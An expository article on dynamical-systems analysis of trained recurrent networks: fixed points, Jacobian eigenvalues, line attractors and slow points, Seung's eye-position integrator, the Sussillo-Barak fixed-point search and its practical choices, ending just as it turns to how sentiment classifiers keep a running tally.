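# Line attractors and fixed points in trained recurrent networks, and the persistence criterion for emotion states

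## Recurrent networks, fixed points and line attractors

A recurrent neural network takes in a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state at each step, using its previous state and the current input. Such networks are often used to judge whether a written review is positive or negative. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, analyzed networks trained for this task and found that the state acts as a running tally. Positive words push the state one way, negative words push it the other way, and the tally persists as the network reads later words.

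Biologists look for a seemingly similar property when they want to know whether an animal has emotion states. The persistence criterion, one proposed mark of such states, requires that a state or the behaviour it drives outlast the stimulus that triggered it. Certain neurons linked to aggression in mice seem to hold their activity much as the review networks hold their tally. Whether a sentiment classifier therefore has what biologists look for in an animal, and how much would follow if it does, depends on what it means for a network to hold a value. Explaining that requires a little mathematics from dynamical systems theory.

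### The hidden state and its update

The list of numbers that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next is its hidden state. Write h(t) for the hidden state at step t and x(t) for the input at that step. One rule then covers everything the network does over time:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

Training shapes the function F. In a network that processes text, each input represents a token, which is roughly a word. A readout turns the hidden state into the network's answer by multiplying each number in the state by a fixed weight and adding up the results. In a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative, a total above zero can mean "positive" and a total below zero "negative".

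*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) defines a state as the variables that, together with the present input, determine what a system does next. In the review network, when the hundredth word arrives, the first ninety-nine can affect the result only through the hidden state, h(t). If "delicious" in the first sentence still affects the result at the end, some feature of the hidden state has persisted through every update in between.

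Neuroscientists usually write the same idea in continuous time, as dh/dt = F(h, x), where F gives the velocity of the state. In the step-by-step version, F gives the next state. This difference changes what the numbers below mean.

### Fixed points and the dynamics around them

A fixed point is a hidden state h* that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. With the input at zero, h* = F(h*, 0). In continuous time, a fixed point is a state where the velocity is zero.

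*Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons to look for fixed points in a network that responds to input. First, a stable fixed point is the simplest model of a memory, because the state stays there and returns after small disturbances. Second, even a complicated nonlinear system behaves almost linearly near a fixed point, so it is possible to predict what it will do there.

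Suppose the state sits a small distance δ(t) away from h*. To a good approximation,

δ(t+1) = J δ(t)

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix that says how a small change in the state alters the next state. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i's next value for each small unit of change in unit j's current value. A second Jacobian does the same for small changes in the input. Both matrices depend on which fixed point one starts from, and both describe only its neighbourhood.

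Multiplying by J over and over is easy to follow along certain directions. An eigenvector of J is a direction that J stretches or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. After k steps, a disturbance along that direction is λ^k times its original size. If |λ| is below 1 it dies away, and if |λ| is above 1 it grows. (Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state spiral, but the size |λ| still settles whether the spiral winds in or out.)

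A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, and unstable if any has magnitude above 1. An unstable point is a repeller if it pushes states away in every direction, and a saddle if it pushes them away along some directions and draws them in along others.

Marginal stability means that a disturbance neither decays nor grows. In discrete time, this requires an eigenvalue of size 1. In continuous time, a disturbance evolves as e^(λt), whose size depends on the real part of λ, so marginal stability requires an eigenvalue with real part 0. An eigenvalue of exactly 0 therefore eliminates a disturbance in a single update in a discrete-time network but preserves it indefinitely in a continuous-time one.

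All this holds exactly for linear systems. In a nonlinear network, an eigenvalue of magnitude 1 doesn't determine whether a perturbation persists, because the small terms that the linear approximation drops can make it slowly decay or grow.

Most eigenvalues are neither 0 nor 1, and it helps to turn them into a length of memory. Along one eigenvector, the size of a disturbance after t steps is |λ|^t times its starting size. An exponential decay with time constant τ has the form e^(−t/τ). Setting the two equal gives |λ| = e^(−1/τ), and taking logarithms gives

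τ = 1/|ln|λ||

which is the formula that Maheswaranathan and colleagues use to express a network's memory in tokens. After τ steps a decaying disturbance has fallen to e^(−1), about 37 percent of where it began. (For a growing one, τ is the time it takes to become e times as large.) The formula is very steep near 1. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives about 9.5 steps, 0.99 gives about 99.5, and 0.999 gives about 999.5. At exactly 1 the time constant is infinite. Small differences in the third decimal place of an eigenvalue can thus separate a network that remembers a sentence from one that remembers a page.

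### A memory made of two units

Two units and no nonlinearity are enough to show how a network keeps some inputs and loses others:

h₁(t+1) = 0.8 h₁(t) + 0.4 h₂(t) + x₁(t)

h₂(t+1) = 0.2 h₁(t) + 0.6 h₂(t) + x₂(t)

The weights form a matrix W with rows (0.8, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6). Since the network is linear, W is also its Jacobian at every state. The eigenvalues solve λ² − 1.4λ + 0.4 = 0, so they are 1 and 0.4.

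The eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1 is (2, 1). With h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and no input, the first equation gives 1.6 + 0.4 = 2 and the second gives 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so the state stays the same. This is true of any multiple of (2, 1), so the network has a line of fixed points. The eigenvector for 0.4 is (1, −1), and activity in that direction shrinks by 60 percent at every step.

These right eigenvectors give the directions in which the network can store activity. The left eigenvectors, rows ℓ for which ℓW = λℓ, determine which inputs end up there. The left eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1 is (1, 1), because each column of W adds up to 1. The update leaves 80 percent of unit 1's activity in place and passes 20 percent to unit 2. It leaves 60 percent of unit 2's activity in place and passes 40 percent to unit 1. No activity is lost, so the total h₁ + h₂ changes only when an input changes it.

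That total determines where the state eventually settles. An input of (1, 0) raises the total to 1, so the state settles at (2/3, 1/3), the only point on the line with that total. An input of (0, 1) also raises the total to 1, so the state settles at the same point. An input of (1, −1) leaves the total unchanged, so its effect fades.

| Steps after the input | Input (1, 0) | Input (0, 1) | Input (1, −1) |
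|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.60) | (0.40, −0.40) |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.16, −0.16) |
| 3 | (0.69, 0.31) | (0.62, 0.38) | (0.06, −0.06) |
| Long run | (2/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/3) | (0, 0) |

In general, the trace that an input x leaves after k steps is the sum, over all eigenvalues λ, of λ^k (ℓ·x) r, where ℓ and r are the corresponding left and right eigenvectors, scaled so that ℓ·r = 1. The left eigenvector determines how much of the input is stored, the eigenvalue sets how fast that amount fades, and the right eigenvector gives the direction in which it is stored. For the input (1, 0) the sum is (2/3, 1/3) + 0.4^k (1/3, −1/3), which reproduces the first column of the table. When W is symmetric, the left and right eigenvectors coincide. Here they differ, so the network stores its memory along (2, 1), while the input's component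 along a different direction determines how much is stored.

If the network receives several inputs one after another, say (1, 0) three times and (−1, 0) once, the total is 2 and the state settles at (4/3, 2/3), regardless of the order of the inputs or the length of the gaps between them. A system that adds up its inputs over time and holds the total is called an integrator. A readout with weights (1, 1) returns the total, 2. A readout with weights (1, −2) returns 0 at every point on the line, so a network with that readout would still hold the total, but the total would not affect its settled output.

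This perfect memory depends on exact weights. Multiplying every weight by 0.99 leaves the eigenvectors unchanged but lowers the eigenvalues to 0.99 and 0.396. The stored total then decays with a time constant of about 99.5 steps, and the origin is the only fixed point. Multiplying every weight by 1.01 makes the stored total grow without limit, reaching about 2.7 times its initial value after a hundred steps.

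Strictly speaking, then, the leaky network has no line of fixed points. It loses about 5 percent of the stored total over five steps, which hardly matters for a short task, but more than 99 percent over five hundred. Slow points are states that the update changes so little that they count as fixed over the length of the task, so whether a state qualifies depends on how long the task lasts.

### Point attractors and line attractors

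*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) defines an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest attractor is a single stable fixed point, called a point attractor.

A small continuous-time system from Sussillo and Barak's *Opening the Black Box* illustrates what point attractors can store. Its equations are dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂. The origin is a saddle, because the Jacobian there has eigenvalues of about 0.37 and −1.37. The system also has point attractors at (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2), where both eigenvalues are −1. Whether it starts at (0.1, 0) or (0.9, 0), it ends up at (1, 1/2). The final state records which side of the saddle the system started on, but not how far from it. This is enough for a switch but would be a poor way to keep a tally, because a mildly favourable opening and a strongly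 favourable one would lead to the same final state.

A line attractor is a line of fixed points to which nearby states return. A state on the line stays where it is, so its position can store an amount. Each point on the line has one eigenvalue of 1, for movement along the line, and all its other eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, so a state pushed slightly off the line returns to it. The two-unit network has this arrangement. The line as a whole is an attractor, but no single point on it is, because a push along the line moves the state permanently.

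A line attractor is robust to noise that pushes the state off the line, because the state returns within a few steps. It is not robust to noise along the line, which changes the state in the same way as a genuine input and so accumulates in the total. No integrator can avoid this, because adding up evidence requires it to retain changes along the line, including those caused by noise.

Exact line attractors do not occur in practice. In *Learning Continuous Attractors in Recurrent Networks*, a paper on training networks to complete pictures of handwritten digits, Sebastian Seung warns against taking the term too literally and uses the example of a ball in a trough. If the bottom of the trough is perfectly level, the ball stays wherever it comes to rest, and the bottom is a true line attractor. Any slight unevenness makes the ball creep. Real networks have an approximate line attractor made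 of slow points, which are states that the network reaches quickly and then drifts along slowly. Seung's evidence that the digit network had learned something like this was that its Jacobian had many eigenvalues close to 1. Such eigenvalues are expected in an approximate line attractor, but they don't show how level the trough is over its whole length.

Line attractors are also harder to build than some other continuous attractors. Khona and Fiete describe networks that hold a direction, such as a compass heading, on a ring of stable states. The weights in these networks must follow the same pattern around the whole ring, but their overall strength need not be exact. In a line attractor built from linear neurons, the strength must be exact so that the feedback cancels the decay of activity.

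### Seung's model of how the brain holds eye position

Two years before the digit paper, Seung had proposed that feedback cancels decay in living brains. To keep the eyes turned to one side, the brain has to send the eye muscles a steady signal, but the command to move is brief. In *Neural Integrators*, a lecture at MIT, Fee (2018) describes "burst" neurons, which fire briefly and encode the eye's velocity, and motor neurons, whose lasting activity encodes its position. Position is the integral of velocity, so some circuit between the burst neurons and the motor neurons must add up the velocity signal and hold the result after the burst ends.

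In *How the brain keeps the eyes still* (1996), Seung argued that the lasting activity patterns in this circuit, which spans the brainstem and cerebellum, form an attractive line of fixed points. Each point on the line corresponds to one eye position. A burst moves the state along the line, and between bursts the state and the eye stay still. Seung proposed that the line comes from positive feedback, which learning tunes very precisely, and that both linear and nonlinear networks can produce it.

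A single neuron cannot do this alone, because its activity leaks away. By Fee's figures an isolated neuron loses its activity with a time constant of 10 to 100 milliseconds, while the whole circuit holds eye position with a time constant of about 30 seconds. Neurons that excite each other can make up the difference. If c is the activity along the direction that stores eye position, and τₙ the time constant of one neuron, then

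dc/dt = ((λ − 1)/τₙ) c + burst input

Here λ is an eigenvalue of the connection weights, not of the Jacobian. When λ = 1, the feedback exactly balances the leak and the circuit is a perfect integrator. The Jacobian's eigenvalue, (λ − 1)/τₙ, is then 0, which is the condition for marginal stability in continuous time. When λ is less than 1, the memory fades with time constant τₙ/(1 − λ). If τₙ is 100 milliseconds, λ must be within about 0.3 percent of 1 for the memory to have a time constant of 30 seconds.

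Fee's two-neuron example shows that a network's behaviour can depend on whether time is continuous or discrete. Each neuron excites the other with strength 1 and neither excites itself, so the weight matrix has eigenvalues of 1, along (1, 1), and −1, along (1, −1). In continuous time, activity along (1, 1) persists, activity along (1, −1) decays quickly, and the pair makes a perfect integrator. In discrete time, the same weights make the two neurons swap values at every step.

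Because the feedback must be finely tuned, too little should let the eye drift back towards the centre, and too much should make it move away from the centre with growing speed. Both happen, and the lecture illustrates the first with an experiment that used a local anaesthetic to weaken the circuit's feedback, and the second with a human patient whose eye movements show an unstable integrator. In a simulation with spiking neurons that Seung and colleagues published in 2000, weakening the connections by 10 percent made the integrator leaky and strengthening them by 10 percent made it unstable.

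One proposal for how the brain could tune the feedback so precisely, which Fee credits to Arnold and Robinson, is that the eye supplies the error signal. If the eye drifts when it should be still, the image slides across the retina, and the brain can turn the feedback up or down until the sliding stops. Researchers tested this on goldfish by measuring eye position and moving the visual scene as though the fish's integrator were leaky or unstable. The integrator adjusted to the false error and became faulty, as one would expect if visual slip sets the tuning. In *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, MacNeil and Eliasmith (2011) propose a tuning rule that they think could also work in the circuits that track head direction and position in space.

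Later work on zebrafish supports the feedback but makes the line less certain. A wiring diagram of the larval brainstem, which Neuroscience News reported, contains the kind of loops among eye-movement neurons that positive feedback needs, but the loops alone do not show whether the stable states form a continuous line or a row of separate points. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* used light to silence neurons in the circuit and fitted a model with several stable fixed points. If that model were right, the eye should linger at the positions that match those points, but the recordings showed it moving evenly through its range. This favours a line, although the researchers note that small stray eye commands or the mechanics of the muscles could have smoothed out the pauses.

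## How fixed points and slow points are found in a trained network

Researchers have the update rule F of an artificial network, so they can compute where the network would go from any state, including states it never visits. In a fish, they can only silence neurons and fit models to what happens next. But a network with 1,000 units has a 1,000-dimensional state space, which is far too large to search on a grid. In 2013, Sussillo and Barak instead treated the search for fixed points and slow points as a minimisation problem, and many later studies of trained networks use their method.

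### Minimising the speed

The method rests on one function,

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

where F(x) is the velocity at state x in continuous time. This is half the squared speed, the same expression as the kinetic energy of an object with a mass of 1. It is never negative, and it is zero at fixed points and nowhere else. In a network that runs in steps, the change in the state over one update takes the place of the velocity, so q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|².

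The search goes like this:

1. Run the trained network on ordinary inputs and record the states it passes through.
2. Choose an input and hold it constant.
3. Pick some of the recorded states at random. From each one, let an optimiser adjust the state until q stops falling.
4. Keep the resulting state if its q is below a threshold, and merge duplicates.
5. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point. Its eigenvalues show whether the point is an attractor, a repeller or a saddle.

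The optimiser in step 3 works much like those used to train networks, but it adjusts only the hidden state and leaves the weights unchanged.

A simpler method, running the network until it stops, usually finds attractors, and running the equations backwards in time finds repellers. Neither finds saddles, because a saddle has directions that lead away from it both forwards and backwards in time. In Sussillo and Barak's two-dimensional system, where a saddle at the origin separates two attractors, a small displacement from the saddle along the direction (1, 0.37) grows as e^(0.37t). An error of one millionth grows to about 1 after 38 time units, so a simulation would end at the saddle only if it started almost exactly on a curve that leads into it. Backwards in time, displacements along (1, −1.37) grow instead, and they grow faster.

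For this system,

q = ½ [(1 − x₁²)² x₂² + (x₁/2 − x₂)²]

From the starting state (0.1, 0), the system goes to the attractor (1, 1/2), but the optimiser, which minimises q, ends at the saddle. The gradient of q is JᵀF, the transposed Jacobian times the velocity. At (0.1, 0), the velocity is (0, 0.05) and the gradient is (0.025, −0.05). The optimiser moves against the gradient, which takes it towards smaller x₁. From (0.9, 0), both the system and the optimiser end at (1, 1/2).

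The optimiser can settle on a saddle because q depends on how fast the state moves, not on whether it moves towards or away from the fixed point. Close to a fixed point, the velocity is about Jδ, where δ is the displacement, so q is about ½|Jδ|², which is positive whether the displacement is growing or shrinking. At the origin, q curves upwards in every direction, with curvatures of about 2.13 and 0.12, so the saddle of the dynamics is a local minimum of q.

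### Ghosts and other slow points

The optimiser can also stop where q is above zero. The gradient JᵀF vanishes at a fixed point, where F is zero, but it also vanishes where Jᵀ maps a nonzero velocity F to zero. That requires only one zero eigenvalue of the Jacobian, and Sussillo and Barak regard it as the most common reason for local minima of q in recurrent networks.

Their second example shows how such a minimum arises:

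dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

Setting both velocity components to zero gives x₁ = x₂ and (x₁ − 1/2)² = −a. When a is negative there are two fixed points, a saddle and an attractor. As a rises to 0 they move together and merge at (1/2, 1/2) in a saddle-node bifurcation. When a is positive the equation has no real solution, so there is no fixed point, but q still has a local minimum at (1/2, 1/2 + a/2), where the velocity is (−a/2, −a/2) and q = a²/4. This minimum is called a ghost. Trajectories converge on it, slow down and then leave.

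The Jacobian at the ghost has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). One eigenvalue is 0, along (1, 1), and the leftover velocity points along the same line. The other is −2, along (1, −1). (Sussillo and Barak give it as −√2 in both the preprint and the journal version, but the two eigenvalues must add up to −2, the sum of the matrix's diagonal.) The state therefore moves quickly onto a line and then slowly along it, much as it would on an approximate line attractor.

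Motion along the slow direction reduces to a standard one-dimensional equation. For small a, the state takes about 2π/√a time units to pass through the ghost, which is about 63 units when a = 0.01 and about 630 when a = 0.0001. For a task that lasts 50 units, the ghost at a = 0.0001 would serve nearly as well as a true fixed point.

A linear approximation around a slow point needs one extra term, because the point itself is moving:

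dδ/dt = J δ + F(xₛ)

Here xₛ is the slow point and F(xₛ) is the remaining drift. Sussillo and Barak give two conditions for the linear term Jδ to be worth studying. The displacement δ must be large enough for Jδ to outweigh the drift, and small enough for Jδ to outweigh the curvature that the approximation omits. At a true fixed point the drift is zero, so the first condition sets no minimum displacement. At a slow point, δ must lie between the two limits. In practice they found the drift negligible.

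The word "ghost" now has several meanings. Sussillo and Barak use it for any place where the optimiser finishes successfully with q above its tolerance. In Koch and Nandan's *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (2026), a ghost must be a non-zero minimum of q, every trajectory that enters its neighbourhood must eventually leave, and it must turn into a saddle-node fixed point as the system's parameters move towards the nearest bifurcation. They point out that such minima also occur in systems that are slow for other reasons, for instance because one variable is much slower than the rest. *A ghost mechanism* (2025), a paper on abrupt learning in recurrent networks, reserves the term for slow points that are stable in every direction except the slow one, whereas Koch and Nandan also allow ghosts that push most trajectories away.

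The origin of a slow point matters for predicting what happens when the weights change, since a small change could turn a ghost back into an attractor and a saddle. It matters much less for how long a network can hold a value, which depends on how fast the state moves and in which direction.

### Two networks taken apart

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on networks whose workings they had not designed. One network had to remember three bits. Each of its three inputs was usually silent, with occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the last pulse while ignoring the other two inputs. The network therefore needed 2³ = 8 memories. They trained a network of 1,000 units, ran it through the transitions between memories, and started the search from 600 of the states it passed through, with the input set to zero.

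The search returned 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each memory. Two have four unstable directions. The other 16 lie between the memories and are saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. States from a large region move toward such a saddle and then leave it in one of two directions.

To check that the network uses these saddles, they varied the strength of the pulse that triggers one transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1). Stronger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle until, past a certain strength, it moved to the new memory. This is good evidence that the saddle marks the border between the two memories, though they show it for only one transition. The pair of points with four unstable directions had no obvious use, so finding a fixed point in a trained network does not establish that the network needs it.

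The method can also find fixed points in a network that never settles. In their second test, Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. For each input, they found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation. (The four slowest oscillations had a second fixed point outside the loop, which they set aside.) Every central point had 198 stable directions and two unstable ones, and the unstable pair had complex eigenvalues α ± iω. The state therefore spirals outwards, turning through ω radians per unit of time, and ω closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases.

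The linear approximation at the point predicts motion surprisingly far away from it. Sussillo and Barak found that the linear part was at least twice as large as the quadratic part along every trajectory. But the approximation matches only the frequency. A linear spiral with a positive α grows forever, so the nonlinear terms must set the amplitude of the wave.

Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, found something similar in a network of 100 units that switches between four rhythms after brief pulses. They examined two of the rhythms and found an unstable fixed point near the average activity of each. The eigenvalues at these points predicted oscillations at 27.7 and 34.4 Hz. When left to run from those averages, the network oscillated at 26.6 and 32.0 Hz. The researchers chose this network from the 20 they had trained because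 largely the same neurons carried both rhythms, so the result doesn't show how common the mechanism is.

### Which input, and which starting states

A network has a different set of fixed points for every constant input. Sussillo and Barak could set the input to zero for the memory network because its input pulses were brief and they wanted to know what happens between pulses. Setting the input to zero would have been a mistake for the sine-wave network, because the points at the centres of its oscillations do not exist without the input that specifies the frequency.

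In many laboratory tasks the input changes only a few times, so it is easy to decide which inputs to hold constant when searching for fixed points. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) studied a network that receives a direction as input, waits and then responds. They treated each period of the task as a separate dynamical system with its own fixed points. This is sensible, but the period before the stimulus and the waiting period have identical inputs. If the network's weights are fixed, the two periods must also have identical fixed points, and any difference between the lists of points found must come from where the search began or which points it kept.

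A sentiment network receives a new word at every step, so whichever constant input the analyst picks never occurs when the network reads text.

*Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) studies networks in which noise enters before the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its total input. Noise does not average out evenly through a curved function, so it shifts where the network settles. The paper therefore searches for fixed points twice, once with a cost function that ignores this shift and once with one that includes it. An analyst who trains a network with noise but searches without it may find slightly different points from the ones the network used.

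The usual reason for starting from visited states is that they lead to the fixed points most likely to matter for the task. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026), for example, uses 1,000 states from normal behaviour. Yamaguti and Nakamura used only six starting states for each rhythm: the average activity and five slightly perturbed copies. All six led to the same point. This suggests that no other fixed point lies very close by, but it gives little information about the rest of the state space.

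The states a network visits are not always near fixed points, either. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues, 2023) calculates where the fixed points lie in a standard model of a chaotic network with random connections. The fixed points and the network's activity occupy different shells of the state space, so a search that starts from the activity would always begin in the wrong shell. Training usually makes a network far more orderly, but the result rules out any general assumption that a network's activity passes close to its fixed points.

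### How slow is slow enough

The threshold on q determines what counts as a fixed point, and researchers set it very differently. For the memory and sine-wave networks, Sussillo and Barak ran the optimiser with a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰, which is about as close to zero as double-precision arithmetic allows. In *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, a study that modelled working memory in schizophrenia, Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025) used no fixed threshold. They ranked about 1,000 candidates by speed and kept the slowest 100. The documentation for rnntoolkit's *fixed points* module gives a default of 10⁻¹².

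| Source | Network | What counts as a fixed or slow point |
|---|---|---|
| Sussillo and Barak | Three-bit memory, sine waves | Optimiser tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ |
| Jamkhandi and colleagues | Trained on a memory task | Tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ |
| rnntoolkit | Any (default setting) | q tolerance of 10⁻¹² |
| Yamaguti and Nakamura | Rhythm switching | q below 10⁻¹⁰; the points they found were below 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Jamkhandi and colleagues | Fitted to monkey motor cortex | Tolerance of 10⁻⁹ |
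| Abulikemu and colleagues | Working memory | Slowest 100 of about 1,000; average cutoffs of 1.54 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.33 × 10⁻⁶ for two delay periods |
| *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* | Activity that encodes location | Speed orders of magnitude below normal |

These numbers are on different scales. Some researchers leave out the factor of ½, which hardly matters, but the size of a time step matters a great deal. Before training, the units in Yamaguti and Nakamura's network moved only 2 percent of the way towards their new values at each step. The distance such a unit covers per step is a fiftieth of its velocity per time constant. Because q uses the square, computing it from the distance per step makes it 2,500 times smaller than computing it from the velocity, for the same dynamics. Adding units also makes q larger, because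 it sums over all of them. A threshold relative to the network's normal speed avoids both problems, although "orders of magnitude" leaves some room for judgement.

A threshold on q can be converted into a distance. If q is half the squared change per step, the state moves √(2q) per step. A q of 10⁻⁹ allows movement of about 0.000045 per step, or 0.045 over a thousand steps if the speed and direction stay the same. Whether this drift is negligible depends on how far apart the network's stored values are.

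Abulikemu and colleagues kept a fixed share of the candidates, which has a different drawback because every network yields 100 points, even if it has nothing close to a fixed point. They call these slow points rather than fixed points. They report that networks with a wider spread along the modelled brain hierarchy had slower points and smaller leading eigenvalues, so their comparison between networks is partly a comparison of how slow the points are.

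Too strict a threshold on q can hide a line attractor. The leaky two-unit integrator, with every weight multiplied by 0.99, holds its total in states of the form c(2, 1). Each update shrinks such a state by 1 percent, so q = 0.00025c². A threshold of 10⁻³ accepts every state on the line out to c = 2, but a threshold of 10⁻¹² accepts only those with c below about 0.00006, which in practice means the origin. The stricter search would find a single stable fixed point and miss the approximate line attractor that holds the total.

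On an approximate line attractor, q forms a long, nearly flat valley. The optimiser drops into the valley quickly, but if it runs for too long it slides along the valley towards the lowest point, so candidates that began far apart end up together. For a network that averages its last two inputs, Sussillo and Barak avoided this by stopping each run as soon as q fell below a chosen cutoff, which kept the points spread out along the valley. They tried cutoffs from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴. An analysis of a suspected line attractor should also try a range of cutoffs, because the way the set of points changes with the cutoff shows how flat q is along the line.

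The number of fixed points found on a line attractor means very little. By default, rnntoolkit treats two points as the same if they lie within 0.001 of each other, so a line of length 1 could yield a handful of "unique" fixed points or about a thousand, depending on how many starting states the analyst supplies.

### Software for the search

*FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) is a toolbox that implements the method, first for TensorFlow and now also for PyTorch, the two main neural network libraries. It works with any update function that the library can differentiate automatically. The user supplies the starting states and the constant input, and the toolbox returns the fixed points it finds and the Jacobian at each one. In its worked example, a network of only 16 LSTM (long short-term memory) units, which are gated, performs the three-bit memory task and again has eight stable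 points with saddles between them. This is a useful check on the original result because the network is so different.

The toolbox automates the optimisation, but the user still makes the two most important choices, the starting states and the input. It once came with tests that ran the search on networks with known fixed points. According to its documentation, those tests stopped working after upgrades to other packages in 2022 and 2023, but the rest of the code should still be usable.

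Clean-up rules in software for finding fixed points can remove real points. By default, rnntoolkit discards any point that lies too far from the starting states. renn, another library for reverse-engineering recurrent networks, has an optional step that removes points with no close neighbour. This step suits a line attractor, where real points have neighbours on both sides, but it would delete an isolated saddle.

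### Searches that can find every point

None of this guarantees a complete list of fixed points, but in piecewise-linear networks every fixed point can be found exactly. Each unit's activation function in such a network consists of straight segments. An example is max(0, z), which is zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. For any given choice of segment for each unit, the update is linear and takes a state x to Wx + b, where W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Its fixed point is (I − W)⁻¹b, where I is the identity matrix, provided the inverse exists. This point is a fixed point of the network only if it puts every unit on its assumed segment.

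A single unit with the update z(t+1) = 0.5 max(0, z(t)) + 1 illustrates the procedure. If z is positive, a fixed point satisfies z = 0.5z + 1, so z = 2. This is positive, as assumed, so 2 is a true fixed point. If z is negative, the equation becomes z = 1, which contradicts the assumption, so 1 is only a "virtual" fixed point.

With 100 such units there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of segments, about 10³⁰, which is too many to check. SCYFI, an algorithm from *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023), uses the virtual points to choose where to search next. In the one-unit example, the virtual point 1 lies in the positive region, so SCYFI searches that region next and immediately finds the true point. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the search time grows only linearly under some conditions, and develops similar tools for networks that run in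 continuous time. SCYFI is a heuristic, and its speed guarantees cover only special cases.

In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) find every fixed point by restricting the network to a low-rank connection matrix, which means that the recurrent input can vary in only R independent directions. Most combinations of segments can then never occur. For N units with D kinks each, the number of combinations to check falls from (D + 1)^N to the sum of D^r × C(N, r) for r from 0 to R, where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r units out of N. With 100 units, one kink each and rank 2, that is 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051. In a test network with 17 fixed points, their method found all of them, while an approximate search that solved the same number of equations generally missed some. For networks of moderate rank, there can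 still be too many combinations to check.

Comparing an approximate search with an enumeration of a network's linear regions gives an unusually direct measure of how much the search misses. This comparison does not carry over directly to the networks researchers usually analyse, which have smooth activation functions and therefore no linear regions to enumerate. For these networks, Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, proposed following curves along which the velocity always points in the same or opposite direction. Fixed points lie on these curves, so tracing a curve can lead from one fixed point to another without restarting the search.

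*From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026), which simplifies trained piecewise-linear networks, warns that two networks can have the same number of fixed points in different places. For its memory tasks, the paper requires exactly 2ⁿ stable points for n bits, with one within 0.3 of each expected location. This test ignores saddles, so a network could pass it and still switch between memories badly. A second score therefore adds reference points and checks whether each has the right type of stability.

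### From a list of points to the dynamics

Even with a complete list of fixed points, the analyst must choose which one to use for the linear approximation at a given state, and the search does not provide a rule for choosing. Following the optimiser from that state is not a reliable way to choose, because it can end at a different fixed point from the one the network reaches. In the two-unit integrator without the leak, the state (1, 0) settles at (2/3, 1/3), but minimising q from (1, 0) leads to (0.8, 0.4), a different point on the same line.

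Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, list this among the weaknesses of the standard method. The usual answer is to take the nearest point. But when they ran the linear approximations forward for many steps, small errors built up and the result drifted away from the real network. They could therefore predict only one step at a time, starting from the true state each time.

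They also raise a theoretical worry about line attractors. The Hartman-Grobman theorem, which justifies linearisation, applies only to fixed points with no marginally stable direction, and every point on a line attractor has one. Smith and colleagues say this has not caused major trouble in practice, which is reassuring but rests on experience rather than theory. For a suspected line attractor, it is safer to run the full network from points along the line and measure the drift.

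An alternative method builds a linear approximation during training, so no separate search for fixed points is necessary afterwards. It trains a second, linear model and a small helper network alongside the recurrent network. At each step, the helper network takes the current state and returns a point to linearise around, and the linear model uses the recurrent network's Jacobian at that point to compute the next state. Training rewards both models for solving the task, keeps their states close together, and penalises the helper network for returning points that are not fixed. The linear model can run through a whole trial with much less error than the standard method makes in single steps.

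However, this joint training can change the network's fixed points. On a version of the three-bit task, the networks that Smith and colleagues trained this way stored the memories in eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, whereas ordinary training had produced a different arrangement. When they continued training an ordinarily trained network with the joint method, its fixed points changed to the new arrangement too. On a task that required adding up evidence, joint training made little difference to the fixed points. The method is therefore good for obtaining a network that is easy to explain, but a researcher who wants to know how an existing sentiment classifier keeps its running total still has to search for its slow points.

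## How a sentiment classifier adds up positive and negative words

In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues did such a search on recurrent networks that classify reviews. These networks were widely used at the time, but it was hard to see how they worked. A plot of every unit's activity over the first 150 words of a review is a tangle of lines, and most single units have no clear meaning, so the researchers studied the hidden state as a whole. In nearly every network, the running tally was the state's position along a line of slow points.

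### The networks and the reviews

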